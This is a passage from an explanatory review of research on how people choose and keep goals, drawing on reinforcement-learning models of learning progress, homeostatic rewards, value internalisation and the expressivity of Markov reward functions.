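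- A search procedure starts with random games, changes them or combines their parts, and keeps the best example it finds of each of 2,000 kinds of game. Without this last step, it might produce endless versions of throwing a ball into a bin.

A hundred people rated a selection of human and computer-generated games without knowing which was which. When the generated games were of the same kinds as the human ones, the two sets' ratings did not differ significantly for fun, creativity, human-likeness or four other measures. When the generated games were of kinds that no participant had invented, raters found them harder to understand, less fun and less human-like. In one of these games, the player got 40 points for each dodgeball in a bin, multiplied by the number of credit cards or CDs in the same bin.

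Recombining familiar parts therefore produces believable goals, but people also seem to sense which parts belong together, and the generator captured this only partly. Raters often disagreed, so the study could have missed small differences between the human games and the similar generated ones. The scoring formula also favoured typical games. Higher-scoring games were more fun and easier to understand, but less creative.

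The method suits goals with a clear test of success. The researchers asked for a scoring system, paid a bonus for games that met their requirements, and left out a few unclear ones. They acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write a program for an abstract goal such as doing well in school.

In a follow-up, *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (2025), Davidson, Todd and colleagues collected 394 goals in a simpler game similar to *Angry Birds*. Players launched a ball at obstacles, bins and portals, then made up a goal and assigned points to it. One player gave 10 points for landing the ball in a basket and 2 for each box it broke on the way. Shots varied only in power, from 1 to 100, and angle, in whole degrees, so the researchers could calculate the score of each of the 36,000 possible shots under each goal.

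This let them measure how precise a player had to be to get the top score. After trying their own goals, people tended to rate the ones that required more precision as harder, though the correlation was weak (0.22). Their ratings before trying showed no such correlation. People can apparently invent a goal without knowing what will make it difficult, which matters for any theory in which they choose goals by estimating their chances of success.

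The researchers also used the programs to infer a player's goal from the shots. For each candidate goal, they calculated how likely someone pursuing it would be to take those shots, then used Bayes' rule to pick the most probable goal. This worked better than chance with two to eight candidates, but was far from perfect. The method also had to choose from a list of ready-made goals. A player who uses Bayes' rule to work out the aim of an unfamiliar game faces the same limitation.

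### Choosing what to get better at

Writing a goal as a program doesn't explain why someone would pursue it. One influential proposal is that people choose activities by their learning progress, meaning how fast their performance or predictions are improving. According to *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, the idea comes from artificial intelligence and robotics, where engineers used it to build agents that explore by themselves.

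Suppose someone is practising three card games. She wins every round of the first. In the second, she has gone from winning 50% of rounds to winning 80%, so her progress is 0.3. The third depends entirely on chance, and she wins half the time however long she plays. Her progress is zero in both the first game and the third. She would choose the second game if she looked for progress, but would keep playing the third if she looked only for difficulty.

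In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tested this with 382 people online. On each turn, participants chose one of four families of cartoon monsters, saw a member of that family and guessed which of two foods it liked. In the easiest family, the food depended on the only feature that varied, such as the size of a monster's flame. In the second, another feature also varied but made no difference. In the third, the food depended on two features together. In the fourth, the food was random, so nobody could learn to predict it, but the researchers didn't tell participants this.

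After 15 compulsory turns with each family, people had 250 turns to spend as they liked. The researchers told about half of them to learn as much as they could about all four families for a test. This group spent 37% of its turns on the random family, more than on any other. The rest had no instructions about learning and slightly favoured the easiest family, at 33%. Still, almost 30% of them mastered all three learnable families.

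The researchers then modelled how attractive each family was to a participant at a given moment:

attractiveness = a × recent accuracy + b × learning progress

Recent accuracy is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 turns with that family, and learning progress is the change in accuracy between the earlier and later parts of those turns. The weights a and b differ from person to person, and a negative value of a means the person prefers families they often get wrong. For 71% of the people who expected a test and 74% of the others, the model with both terms fit better than a model with only one, even after a penalty for its extra weight.

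People who were more sensitive to their progress also tended to learn better. Among people whose choices mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out families with low accuracy. The second group spent more time on the random monsters. People weren't assigned to these strategies, though, so good learners may just be more likely to notice their progress.

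The result is less clear-cut than the study's title suggests. Learning progress helps predict what people choose, but the study doesn't show that most people seek it. The average weight on progress was only slightly above zero in both groups, and individual weights varied so much that many must have been negative, meaning those people tended to move away from families where they were improving.

More direct evidence comes from *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (2022), in which Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people explore environments where events followed noisy but learnable patterns. People were more likely to stay in an environment when they were making more progress there. When they moved, the progress they expected to make in the next environment and how new it looked both influenced their choice.

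Researchers still disagree about how to define progress. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue that a common formula may not guide exploration well, and propose counting the size of a change whatever its direction. By their measure, a player whose accuracy suddenly fell from 80% to 50% would have a reason to continue, since the drop might mean that the rules had changed and there was something new to learn. They think new experiments are needed to tell the versions apart.

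### Progress that doesn't show in the results

People can also make progress while failing every time. Someone who has forgotten the code to a lock and tries one combination after another has fewer left to try after each failure. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2024), call this latent learning progress. People can't observe it in their results, but they can infer it from what they know about the task and what they have already tried.

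In their experiment, 175 students played alchemists who had to discover the recipes for six potions. On each of 144 turns, a student picked a potion, added ingredients in some order and found out whether the recipe was right. Four ingredients were available for each potion. A recipe that used two of them had 4 × 3 = 12 possibilities, and one that used all four had 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. The correct recipe never changed, so a student never needed to repeat a failed attempt.

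The researchers represented latent progress by the share of recipes a student had yet to try:

share left = 1 − recipes tried ÷ possible recipes

After a student tries nine different wrong recipes for a two-ingredient potion, the share left is 1 − 9/12 = 0.25. Ordinary learning progress is still zero, because the student has never succeeded. Once the student finds the recipe, the researchers set the share left to zero.

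They compared five models of how students chose potions, all of which included the student's past success with each potion. The model that added latent progress received 63% of the weight in the comparison, one that also accounted for shared parts of recipes received 22%, and the one with ordinary learning progress received only 12%. In the best model, students preferred potions that they hadn't mastered and that had few recipes left to try.

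A simpler explanation would be that students picked a potion and kept at it until they succeeded. They would then often choose potions with few recipes left, even if they never thought about how many remained. To check this, the researchers added to the model a tendency to repeat earlier choices. This improved the model's predictions, but the same kind of progress still explained the choices best.

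In the formula, the share left is zero for a solved potion, so a student attracted only by a low share would like solved potions best. The model avoids this because students also preferred potions with which they had had little success. Once a student finds a recipe, these two influences work in opposite directions, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes. The formula also applies only to tasks with a known number of possible solutions, and few goals outside a laboratory are like that.

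Students differed a great deal. Many worked on one potion until they had solved it, then moved on to the next. Eight students kept making the same few potions. They succeeded on 67% of turns while they could choose, but on only 46% in a final test that included all the potions. Choosing goals they did well at had left them less prepared for goals that someone else chose.

### Choosing goals by expected surprise

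Learning progress explains why people leave a task they have mastered, but it doesn't connect easily with the rewards and values of reinforcement learning. In *Subjective functions* (2025), the psychologist Samuel Gershman proposes a theory that does. It describes a learner with two levels. The upper level picks a goal, and the lower level learns to reach it by standard reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else.

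The upper level needs its own standard for choosing goals. If it selected goals only for their high value, it would pick the easiest one again and again. Gershman suggests that it should instead select goals that will turn out better than expected, by maximising the expected sum of future reward prediction errors, with later errors counted for less.

This sum has a simple form. Let V̂ be the learner's current estimate of a state's value, with V̂₀ for the present state, V̂₁ for the next and so on. The first three prediction errors, discounted by γ, are:

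δ₀ = r₀ + γV̂₁ − V̂₀

γδ₁ = γr₁ + γ²V̂₂ − γV̂₁

γ²δ₂ = γ²r₂ + γ³V̂₃ − γ²V̂₂

When we add these up, the γV̂₁ in the first line cancels the −γV̂₁ in the second, and the γ²V̂₂ in the second cancels the −γ²V̂₂ in the third. The same happens all the way along. The only estimate that remains is −V̂₀, because the last term in the series shrinks towards zero. The rewards that remain, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, have an expected sum of V, the true value of pursuing the goal. If U stands for the expected sum of prediction errors, then:

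U = V − V̂

The cancellation works only if the estimates stay fixed, or change very slowly, while the learner adds up the errors. But the learner uses those errors to update its estimates, so the formula is an approximation.

Suppose a girl in a garden is deciding what to try. If we ignore discounting, the value of each goal is her chance of achieving it. She can do a cartwheel 90% of the time and knows it, so U = 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. She could do a handstand 60% of the time but thinks her chance is only 20%, so U = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. She has no chance of jumping over the house and knows that too, so U = 0 − 0 = 0. She therefore chooses the handstand. As she learns how often she can do it, her estimate rises towards 0.6, U falls towards zero, and she looks for another goal.

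People also enjoy doing things they are already good at. Gershman allows for this by mixing the two standards:

attractiveness = αV + (1 − α)U

With α = 0.25, the cartwheel scores 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225 and the handstand scores 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.45. Once the girl knows exactly how good she is at handstands, their score drops to 0.15, so she goes back to cartwheels.

In Gershman's theory, a learner that rewarded itself for doing nothing, like a can-collecting robot that rewrote its reward function, would soon expect the reward. V̂ would then equal V, and doing nothing would lose its appeal. In this model, people control which outcomes count as rewards, but not the formula they use to choose those outcomes. Gershman notes that the two levels can be rewritten as a single level with a larger set of states.

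A serious problem is that the girl can't calculate 0.6 − 0.2 unless she already knows the 0.6. If she did know it, her estimate would be 0.6 and U would be zero. A learner that made full use of its information would expect a prediction error of zero for every goal, so it would have no reason to prefer one to another. The problem is worse if she still has to learn the technique. Her true chance might then be 20% with her present skill and 60% only after practice, so she would have to estimate her chance of success with a skill she doesn't yet have.

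She could rely on experience. If her last few handstands went better than she expected, the next few may too. But this is close to ordinary learning progress, and it doesn't help with a goal she has never tried. She could also use other knowledge, such as a friend her age having learned to do a handstand in a week. The students may have done the same by tracking how many recipes remained. Gershman recognises that the upper level has to predict which goals will bring positive errors, but says the theory isn't yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm.

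Taken literally, the formula also makes a doubtful prediction about overconfident people. If someone thinks a new restaurant has an 80% chance of success when the true figure is 30%, then U = 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so the formula predicts that she won't open it. Yet people seem to start many projects because they overestimate their chances, which would be easy to explain if they chose by V̂ alone.

Gershman supports the theory with a range of existing findings. In a gambling experiment, people's moment-to-moment happiness depended strongly on whether recent results had been better or worse than expected. People also tend to prefer wages that rise over time, even if they earn less in total. Both findings suggest that people value improvement and pleasant surprises. But both predate the theory, and neither involved choosing a goal.

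Gershman also interprets the children's detours as a way to learn. Jumping for a pencil has a less predictable result than taking one from a cup, so a child learns more about what she can do. This conflicts with Chu and Schulz's view that play may be valuable for thinking even when it teaches children nothing about their abilities. The two explanations make different predictions about repetition. If surprise attracts children to the spiral, they should lose interest once they know they can follow it. The child who went around five times is weak evidence against this, though she may have been trying to go faster each time.

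Gershman lists several tests still to be done. Simulations need to test when the method leads a learner to master many goals efficiently, and whether it still works when the number of possible goals is enormous. Experiments with people need to test whether the theory predicts which goals they choose, and whether differences in α explain differences between people. Experiments with animals could test whether dopamine, which carries something like a prediction error, influences the choice of goals.

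### Why people stick to their goals

If people continually chose whatever seemed likely to surprise them most, they would rarely finish anything. A runner in the last mile of a marathon may be certain she will finish. V and V̂ are then equal and U is zero, so almost any new project would look better. To finish, she has to stop comparing the race with other things she could do. Gershman's model does this by alternating between choosing a goal and pursuing it. He points out that such a learner may persist with a bad goal, as people do.

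*The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) reviews the evidence that people stay with their goals longer than seems sensible. People become attached to goals before they have spent anything on them, so this persistence can't be due only to the sunk-cost effect, a common explanation in which people continue with something because they have already spent time or money on it. In one study, adults and children chose between two goals and learned what each would cost either before or after choosing. Those who learned the costs after choosing tended to stick with their choice, though they hadn't yet invested in it.

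Holton and colleagues argue that this stubbornness is often useful, partly because thinking takes effort. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can ignore every other recipe for the rest of the day and concentrate on getting the ingredients. If the usual shop has no pasta sheets, she may drive across town for some without considering a curry instead. People are often flexible about how to achieve a goal while hardly reconsidering the goal itself. A firm plan also lets other people help, since a housemate who offers to buy the pasta needs to know that dinner will still be lasagne.

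Commitment also protects a decision from temptation. In the morning, a person may clearly prefer cooking dinner at home to buying an expensive takeaway, but they can briefly prefer the takeaway when they are hungry and it is next door. Some evidence suggests that having a goal in mind makes temptations less noticeable. In one experiment, people reminded of a goal such as studying were slower to recognise a word for a competing temptation, such as "basketball".

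A goal can also motivate people in ways that its original purpose can't. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed that people may take up a sport for exercise or company, but once they are playing, they want to win. Trying to score also helps a footballer decide where to kick the ball, which trying to be healthy doesn't. Similarly, a child may spend half an hour building a tower because she wants to finish it, even though it has no value to her afterwards and she knocks it down straight away.

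The same mechanisms can do harm. A footballer who came to spend time with friends may ruin the afternoon by caring too much about the score, and some runners finish races despite serious injuries. Holton and colleagues expect persistence to be most useful when there are many alternatives, when it is hard to find out about them, when temptations are likely, and when the purpose of the goal is too distant or abstract to guide each step. In many laboratory tasks, a better option is obvious and switching to it is easy, so persisting looks like a mistake.

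People do give up eventually, and they seem to base the decision more on how their current goal is going than on how it compares with others. In a 2024 experiment by Holton and colleagues, participants worked towards a chosen goal while the values of that goal and the alternatives kept changing. As they got further, they paid less and less attention to improvements in the alternatives, but they still responded when their own goal lost value. More committed participants were also worse at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives. Animals decide whether to leave a patch of food in a similar way, by comparing what they are finding there with a remembered average instead of inspecting every other patch.

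These findings show how people persist, but the claim that persistence benefits them rests mainly on argument. If persistence is an adaptation to circumstances, people should persist more when temptations are common and less when alternatives are easy to compare. Holton and colleagues list whether they do as an open question. Studies of mental health suggest that the right amount of persistence varies between people. In the general population, people who let go of goals more easily tend to report less stress and better wellbeing. Among people at risk of depression, however, those who let go more easily tend to have more symptoms, possibly because depression makes people give up on goals.

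## Where the underlying rewards come from

A defender of the reinforcement learning model can argue that evolution built a reward function into people's brains. Over a lifetime, people learn which activities tend to bring rewards such as a full stomach, other people's approval or the satisfaction of finishing something, and they adopt goals accordingly. This could explain even the goal of a man who decides to park in every space of a supermarket car park, though nobody seems to have given him a reward for it. The reward function would then be fixed before learning starts and outside the learner's control, even though the learner's own brain computes it.

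This defence works only if it explains what evolution put into the reward function and how the same function could lead people to such different goals.

### Why evolution might reward play

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the first question into a mathematical problem. Evolution favours animals with high fitness, which means success in reproducing. But an animal can hardly learn from its number of descendants, because that information comes too late. It needs rewards that arrive sooner. Singh and colleagues therefore imagine an outer process that tries out many reward functions. Each learner spends a lifetime learning to maximise the reward it has been born with, and the outer process then measures its fitness. The optimal reward function, r*, is the one that produces the fittest learners on average:

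r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one lifetime, F(h) is its fitness, and E is the average over lifetimes in all the environments where a learner might be born.

In one simulation, an agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating added 1 to its fitness and drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The corners varied between lifetimes, so each agent had to learn where to go. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and this one produced the fittest agents:

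| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A meal satisfied the agent for only one step, so it was nearly always hungry and the top row mattered most. In that row, the reward was 0.04 lower when the agent was also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one based on eating alone also penalised thirst, although drinking never added to fitness directly. If the penalty was too large, the agent drank so often that it ate too little.

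In another simulation, the food was in boxes, and in one version the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function made opening boxes rewarding in itself. Agents with this function played with the empty boxes, so they were ready when food appeared, while agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn that boxes mattered.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues add an example in which the reward makes up for a weakness in the learner. A simulated bird searched three corridors for a worm that stayed hidden until the bird reached it. Each time the bird ate one, another appeared in a different corridor. The bird planned its moves but couldn't take into account where it had already looked. When eating was its only reward, it got stuck and ate about one worm in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate about 61.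 With the best reward function, which mostly rewarded actions the bird hadn't taken recently, it ate about 409.

On this account, curiosity and play can be as basic as hunger. In animal experiments that support this idea, rats cross an electrified grid to explore somewhere new, and monkeys press a bar to look out of a window. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little chance to associate exploring with food. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to fitness. The students who solved Soma puzzles without pay would then also have been following an inherited reward.

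The simulations show that such rewards would be useful, not that evolution produced them. The researchers chose the measure of fitness, decided which features a reward could depend on, and searched thoroughly for the best combination. Evolution may find worse rewards than that search did. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes simulations in which reward functions evolve through birth and death. Evolution stopped when food was too plentiful, and rewards for less important foods were less stable than rewards for normal foods.

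### "Reward is enough"

If evolution can supply simple rewards, those rewards might produce complicated behaviour. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. One of its examples is a squirrel that acts to minimise hunger. To do that in a real wood, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead rivals who might steal them. It doesn't need a separate reward for each ability.

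Silver and colleagues draw their main evidence from AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from rewards given only for winning and losing. Earlier researchers had studied openings, shapes and endgames as separate problems, but AlphaZero learned to handle all of them because doing so helped it win, and it found new openings. They expect richer environments to produce a wider range of abilities. By the same reasoning, people might have developed the ability to set themselves goals because it helped their ancestors obtain food, safety and allies.

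However, the hypothesis is about abilities and doesn't identify anyone's reward function. Silver and colleagues think many different rewards would produce similar abilities, since a squirrel that maximised its survival time would also need to find nuts. If so, we can't infer what people find rewarding from their ability to plan or speak. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) rejects the whole approach. He traces it to *Homo economicus*, the imaginary person in economics who always maximises gain, and thinks it largely repeats radical behaviourism.

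### Rewards from bodily needs

Hunger and thirst are the easiest rewards to specify, because physiologists can measure what the body needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from set points, the levels of temperature, blood sugar and so on that the body tries to maintain. They define the drive, D, as a measure of how far the body is from its set points. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

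reward = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose D is the square of the distance from the set point. Someone who is 40 units below their set point for energy eats a meal worth 30 units and ends up 10 below. The reward is 40² − 10² = 1,500. If they had started only 10 below, the same meal would have taken them to 20 above, for a reward of 10² − 20² = −300. The same rule makes the meal rewarding to a hungry person and punishing to one who is almost full.

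The full formula covers several needs, and an urgent need can reduce the value of satisfying another. For example, D could be √(a⁴ + b⁴), where a is the distance from the set point for energy and b is the distance from the set point for water. If the person isn't thirsty, b is 0 and the first meal is still worth 1,500. If they are also 60 units short of water, the same meal is worth about 338.

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that a learner who maximises this reward keeps its body as stable as it can, provided it discounts the future. With time divided into steps, the rewards are D₀ − D₁, then D₁ − D₂ and so on. Discounting them by γ and collecting the terms gives:

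return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The learner can't change D₀, its starting distance, so it gets the highest return by keeping later distances small, especially the early ones. Without discounting, the intermediate distances cancel, and only the first and last affect the return. A learner that nearly starved before eating would then do as well as one that ate promptly.

The theory builds on the work of the psychologist Clark Hull, who argued in the 1940s that animals learn whatever reduces their drives. Hull's version could not easily explain behaviour that anticipates a need. In one experiment, animals received a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. When the signal came without the alcohol, the animals' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to prepare for the drop. Keramati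 and Gutkin's simulated learner does the same, since preparing keeps it closer to its set point over the whole day.

Hull's theory also couldn't explain why thirsty animals learn to peck a key that delivers water to the mouth but not one that delivers the same amount straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates from taste and smell how much a food or drink will help, and learns from the estimate. That would explain why animals like saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies their theory to dopamine responses that depend on both the taste of salt and whether the animal needs it.

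Overeating is harder to explain. Keramati and Gutkin give their simulated learner a bonus for very tasty food regardless of need, so it eats past its set point, as people do. But if a theorist can add a bonus whenever someone acts against their bodily needs, the theory becomes difficult to refute.

### From meals to careers

In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield extend set points to abstract goals. They start from what they call the reward paradox, the objection that animals receive only sensations from the world and have to infer what these are worth. They suggest that people do this by measuring progress towards desired states, which can include financial security, moral worth or professional status as well as a full stomach.

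A school student choosing a career has too many possible futures to compare them all and pick the most rewarding. In Juechems and Summerfield's account, she first decides to become a lawyer and then looks for ways to get closer to that goal. She studies for her exams and turns down some parties. Each step is rewarding because it brings her closer to the goal she has already set.

They cite a study of New York taxi drivers, who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. A driver would earn more by working longer on busy days and less on quiet ones. In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, participants ran a virtual zoo and earned money according to whichever they had fewer of, lions or elephants, so two lions and six elephants earned two units. Their choices depended both on how many animals were on offer and on which species they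 had fewer of, and activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex reflected how far each choice corrected the imbalance. But the rules paid people to keep the numbers balanced, so although the result shows that people can track an imbalance between two assets, it doesn't show that they would try to correct one without being paid.

Juechems and Summerfield accept that people do some things purely for pleasure, like having another bite of dessert when already full. They also acknowledge the bigger problem that evolution may have set the desired level of water in the body, but can't have set anyone's desire to become a lawyer. This leaves them with the circularity that Molinaro and Collins found in their own account, in which goals determine rewards and rewards determine goals. They suggest that people may develop more complex goals as ways to meet simple needs, and that they get others from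 friends and advertising, but admit that they don't know how people arrive at their goals.

### Learning from a caregiver

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) model how people might acquire lasting goals from others. A child may tidy up because a parent praises her, but an ordinary reinforcement learner would stop tidying once the parent left. They propose that children learn to predict their caregivers' approval and then use that prediction as their own reward.

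They tested this with a simulated agent on a five-by-five grid with three blocked squares. Each move forward subtracted 0.045 from the agent's reward, and a simulated caregiver gave a reward of 0.4 whenever the agent reached a green square. A five-move trip therefore earned 0.4 − 0.225 = 0.175. Without the caregiver, the same trip earned −0.225, so the agent did better to stay put. An ordinary agent that had spent 6,000 rounds with the caregiver quickly stopped going to the green square after the caregiver left.

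A second agent also trained a neural network to predict the caregiver's rewards, and used the predictions when the caregiver was absent:

total reward = cost of moving + caregiver's reward, if present, or predicted reward, if absent

This agent kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. It could also learn something new by itself. After training with one blocked square, it practised with five, and it learned almost as well from its internal rewards as it would have from the caregiver's real ones. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second agent reached the goal, which required the first to move a boulder out of the second's way. The first agent kept helping after the caregiver had gone.

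Internalisation failed when the network had too little experience. With a twelfth of the training data, the agent collected more and more internal reward while reaching the green square less often. It had found a loop that its network mistakenly rated highly, and there was no caregiver to correct it.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from accurate feedback. If the caregiver praised it for moving the boulder, it would come to value moving boulders, even when nobody needed to get past. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner think a more sophisticated learner would have to work out whether the caregiver approves of an action in itself or only as a means to something else. Their model also doesn't explain why external rewards sometimes reduce interest in an activity, as they did for the nursery children who drew for a promised certificate. An agent of this kind would instead learn to reward itself for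 drawing after receiving certificates for it.

The agent's internal reward depends on who raised the agent, so it isn't fixed before learning starts. A defender can reasonably reply that the agent's underlying response to approval and its method of predicting approval are fixed. But the inherited reward function is then much less informative, because two children could inherit the same one and grow up to want very different things.

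### What the innate part contains

The innate drives include the drives to avoid pain and to eat when hungry. They seem to depend mainly on the hypothalamus and brainstem, evolutionarily old parts of the brain that regulate the body, while the cortex and basal ganglia do much of the learning. If innate rewards are to explain why people often feel compassion and follow norms, they must also include social drives, but scientists have only tentative theories of how those drives work.

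Most AI researchers, and most neuroscientists who work with ideas from AI, study how a learner maximises a reward rather than what the reward is. Yet a small change to the reward function can completely change what a learner does. For example, the same learning algorithm that would make a program very good at winning a board game will make it very good at losing if the program gets +1 for a loss and −1 for a win.

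Whether the brain uses reinforcement learning depends partly on the definition. In the broad sense, the term means that actions with good results become more likely. The psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed this idea long before AI researchers adopted the term, and there is plenty of evidence for it, even in simple animals. It is much more doubtful that the brain uses reinforcement learning in the narrower sense of maximising a sum of future rewards discounted at a constant rate. The defence of inherited rewards relies only on the broad sense.

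### Being trained by reward and wanting it

Even if innate rewards shape everything people learn, people may not be aiming at reward. Suppose a boy's grandmother praises him whenever he cooks. The praise strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, such as tasting the sauce and wondering whether it needs salt. Thirty years later, he cares about making good sauces, and he might well refuse a pill that produced the same feeling as making a perfect one. He would have learned to seek praise for its own sake only if thoughts about praise had been guiding his cooking.

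The claim that chosen goals serve the reward function can therefore mean either that people pursue their goals to get reward, or only that past rewards gave them those goals. The evidence for inherited drives supports the second meaning better.

In simulations by Singh and colleagues, the outer process selected agents for fitness, measured by meals eaten, but the best agents also got rewards for drinking and playing with boxes. Similarly, a process that trains people with rewards may leave them caring about sauces, friends or parking spaces. The simulations don't prove that this happens in people, but they show why we can't assume that a learner wants whatever its training selected for.

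Mathematical proofs that a learner will find the most rewarding behaviour don't settle the matter either. They typically assume that the learner tries every action in every situation many times. A person who learned this way would have to try heroin. Most people can decline because they foresee that addiction would make them neglect what they care about now.

A defender can answer that the learning rule works the same way whether or not anyone wants reward. That is correct, and reinforcement learning can still be a theory of how people acquire goals, but the defender has to give up the idea that those goals are means of getting reward. A better reply is that some learners do aim at reward. The simulated bird chose its moves by calculating how much reward each plan would bring, and people sometimes seem to do something similar. If people who weren't very hungry could have either a meal they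 wouldn't enjoy or the enjoyment without the meal, many would probably choose the enjoyment. How much human planning works like this is an empirical question, complicated because pleasure may not be the same as the brain's reward signal.

### How far back the explanation has to go

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025, revised 2026) object that set points only postpone the question of where reward comes from. The standard model takes reward as given. Homeostatic theories derive it from set points and attribute those to evolution. But evolution can't begin until something exists that maintains and copies itself, so they think a full explanation has to include the physics of how such a thing could arise.

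Hamidi and Deacon favour a theory called autogenesis, in which two chemical processes sustain each other. In one, molecules speed up each other's production, and in the other, molecules assemble into a container. Either process alone would use up the conditions it depends on. When the two are combined, the first supplies material for the container, and the container keeps the reacting molecules from drifting apart. This system can succeed or fail at lasting without a designer to decide what counts as success. Hamidi and Deacon therefore regard it as a minimal example of something that acts on its own behalf. They acknowledge that it falls far short of a theory of human agency, and that they haven't shown how a similar process would work in the brain.

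Keramati and Gutkin already treat set points as something evolution adjusts, so they can accept most of this. A theory of learning doesn't have to explain where set points ultimately come from, because physiologists can measure how much water a body maintains and use the result to predict when an animal will drink. The objection is stronger when the theory is extended to careers, because nobody has an independent way to measure a set point for professional status.

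### Can a reward function explain anything?

A theorist can write down a reward function that the man in the car park is maximising, whatever he does. If he carries on, the theorist can say he gets a reward of 1 for each new space, and if he gives up halfway, that he found stopping more rewarding. Because a reward inferred this way can fit any behaviour, it doesn't predict what he will do. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) makes a similar criticism of Silver and colleagues' hypothesis, calling it "so vague as to be almost meaningless" because they support it by pointing out that known solutions are consistent with it.

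Silver and colleagues concede that a suitably chosen reward can produce any behaviour, but reply that they are making a much stronger claim, that a simple reward will produce abilities nobody designed it to produce. Researchers can test this on machines by choosing the reward first and seeing what the machine learns, as they did with AlphaZero. They can't do the same with people, whose innate rewards are already in place.

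For bodily needs, Keramati and Gutkin have a better answer. They point out that behaviourists risk circularity if they define reward as whatever animals seek and then explain behaviour as seeking reward. Their own theory defines reward by the state of the body, which researchers can measure without watching what the animal chooses. It makes predictions that could be wrong, such as that a very large helping of food should be less rewarding than a moderate one, and that an animal that has to accept both a helpful outcome and a harmful one should take the helpful one first. Singh and colleagues avoid the circle by deriving reward from fitness instead of behaviour.

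Neither approach yet explains the man's car park project. A defender might suggest that evolution made it satisfying to complete a set, because people who enjoyed finishing things got more useful work done. To test this, researchers could measure how strongly people respond to completing things in one setting, such as jigsaws, and use the results to predict who takes up long, pointless projects and who abandons them. If the predictions succeeded, a taste for completion would explain why the man kept going, but not why he chose parking spaces.

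## Can every human goal be written as a reward function?

A theorist can always find a reward function that fits a single course of action, such as the man's in the car park. Representing a goal is harder, because a goal usually allows several courses of action and rules out the rest. Even a reward function that represents someone's goal may not explain their behaviour. Researchers have proved much about which goals reward functions can represent, but they disagree about how much these functions explain.

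### Matching socks

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who knows which policies she would accept from a learner, Bob, and has to convey this to him through rewards. She uses a Markov reward function, which depends only on Bob's current situation and action. It has to give every acceptable policy a higher return than every unacceptable one. Abel and colleagues prove that for some environments and some sets of acceptable policies, no such function exists.

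One of their examples has the same structure as putting on socks. Every morning, a person puts a sock on the left foot and then one on the right, and each sock can be red or blue. The feet are the states, which alternate whatever the person does, and the colours are the actions. The person wants the socks to match but doesn't care what colour they are.

Let L(red) be the reward for a red sock on the left foot, R(blue) the reward for a blue sock on the right foot, and so on. The returns for one morning are:

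V(red, red) = L(red) + R(red)

V(blue, blue) = L(blue) + R(blue)

V(red, blue) = L(red) + R(blue)

V(blue, red) = L(blue) + R(red)

The returns of the two matching pairs add up to L(red) + R(red) + L(blue) + R(blue). The returns of the two odd pairs add up to the same four rewards in a different order, so:

V(red, red) + V(blue, blue) = V(red, blue) + V(blue, red)

The two sides are equal, but the left would be larger if each matching pair earned more than each odd pair, so no choice of rewards can work. Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies both right-foot rewards by γ. Repeating the routine every morning doesn't help either, because it multiplies all four returns by the same amount.

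The problem disappears if the person remembers the left sock. They then choose the right sock in one of two states, one after a red left sock and one after a blue one. A reward of 1 for a matching right sock and 0 for everything else gives both matching pairs a total of 1 and both mismatched pairs a total of 0.

The number of possible states grows quickly as each state records more of the past. An obvious reward for the man in the car park is 1 for each space he hasn't used before. This depends on where he has already parked, so the state has to record which spaces he has used. In a car park with 20 spaces, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations.

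A reward function that produces the right behaviour without representing the goal might satisfy a practical designer, but it can fail when circumstances change. Suppose Alice only wants Bob to wear matching socks. If she gives him 1 for every red sock and 0 for every blue one, he will wear a red pair every day, and nobody will notice that the reward function doesn't represent her goal. But if a red sock goes missing, he will wear odd socks, because one red and one blue earn him 1 while two blue socks earn him 0. Abel and colleagues prove a related result, that a goal can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them.

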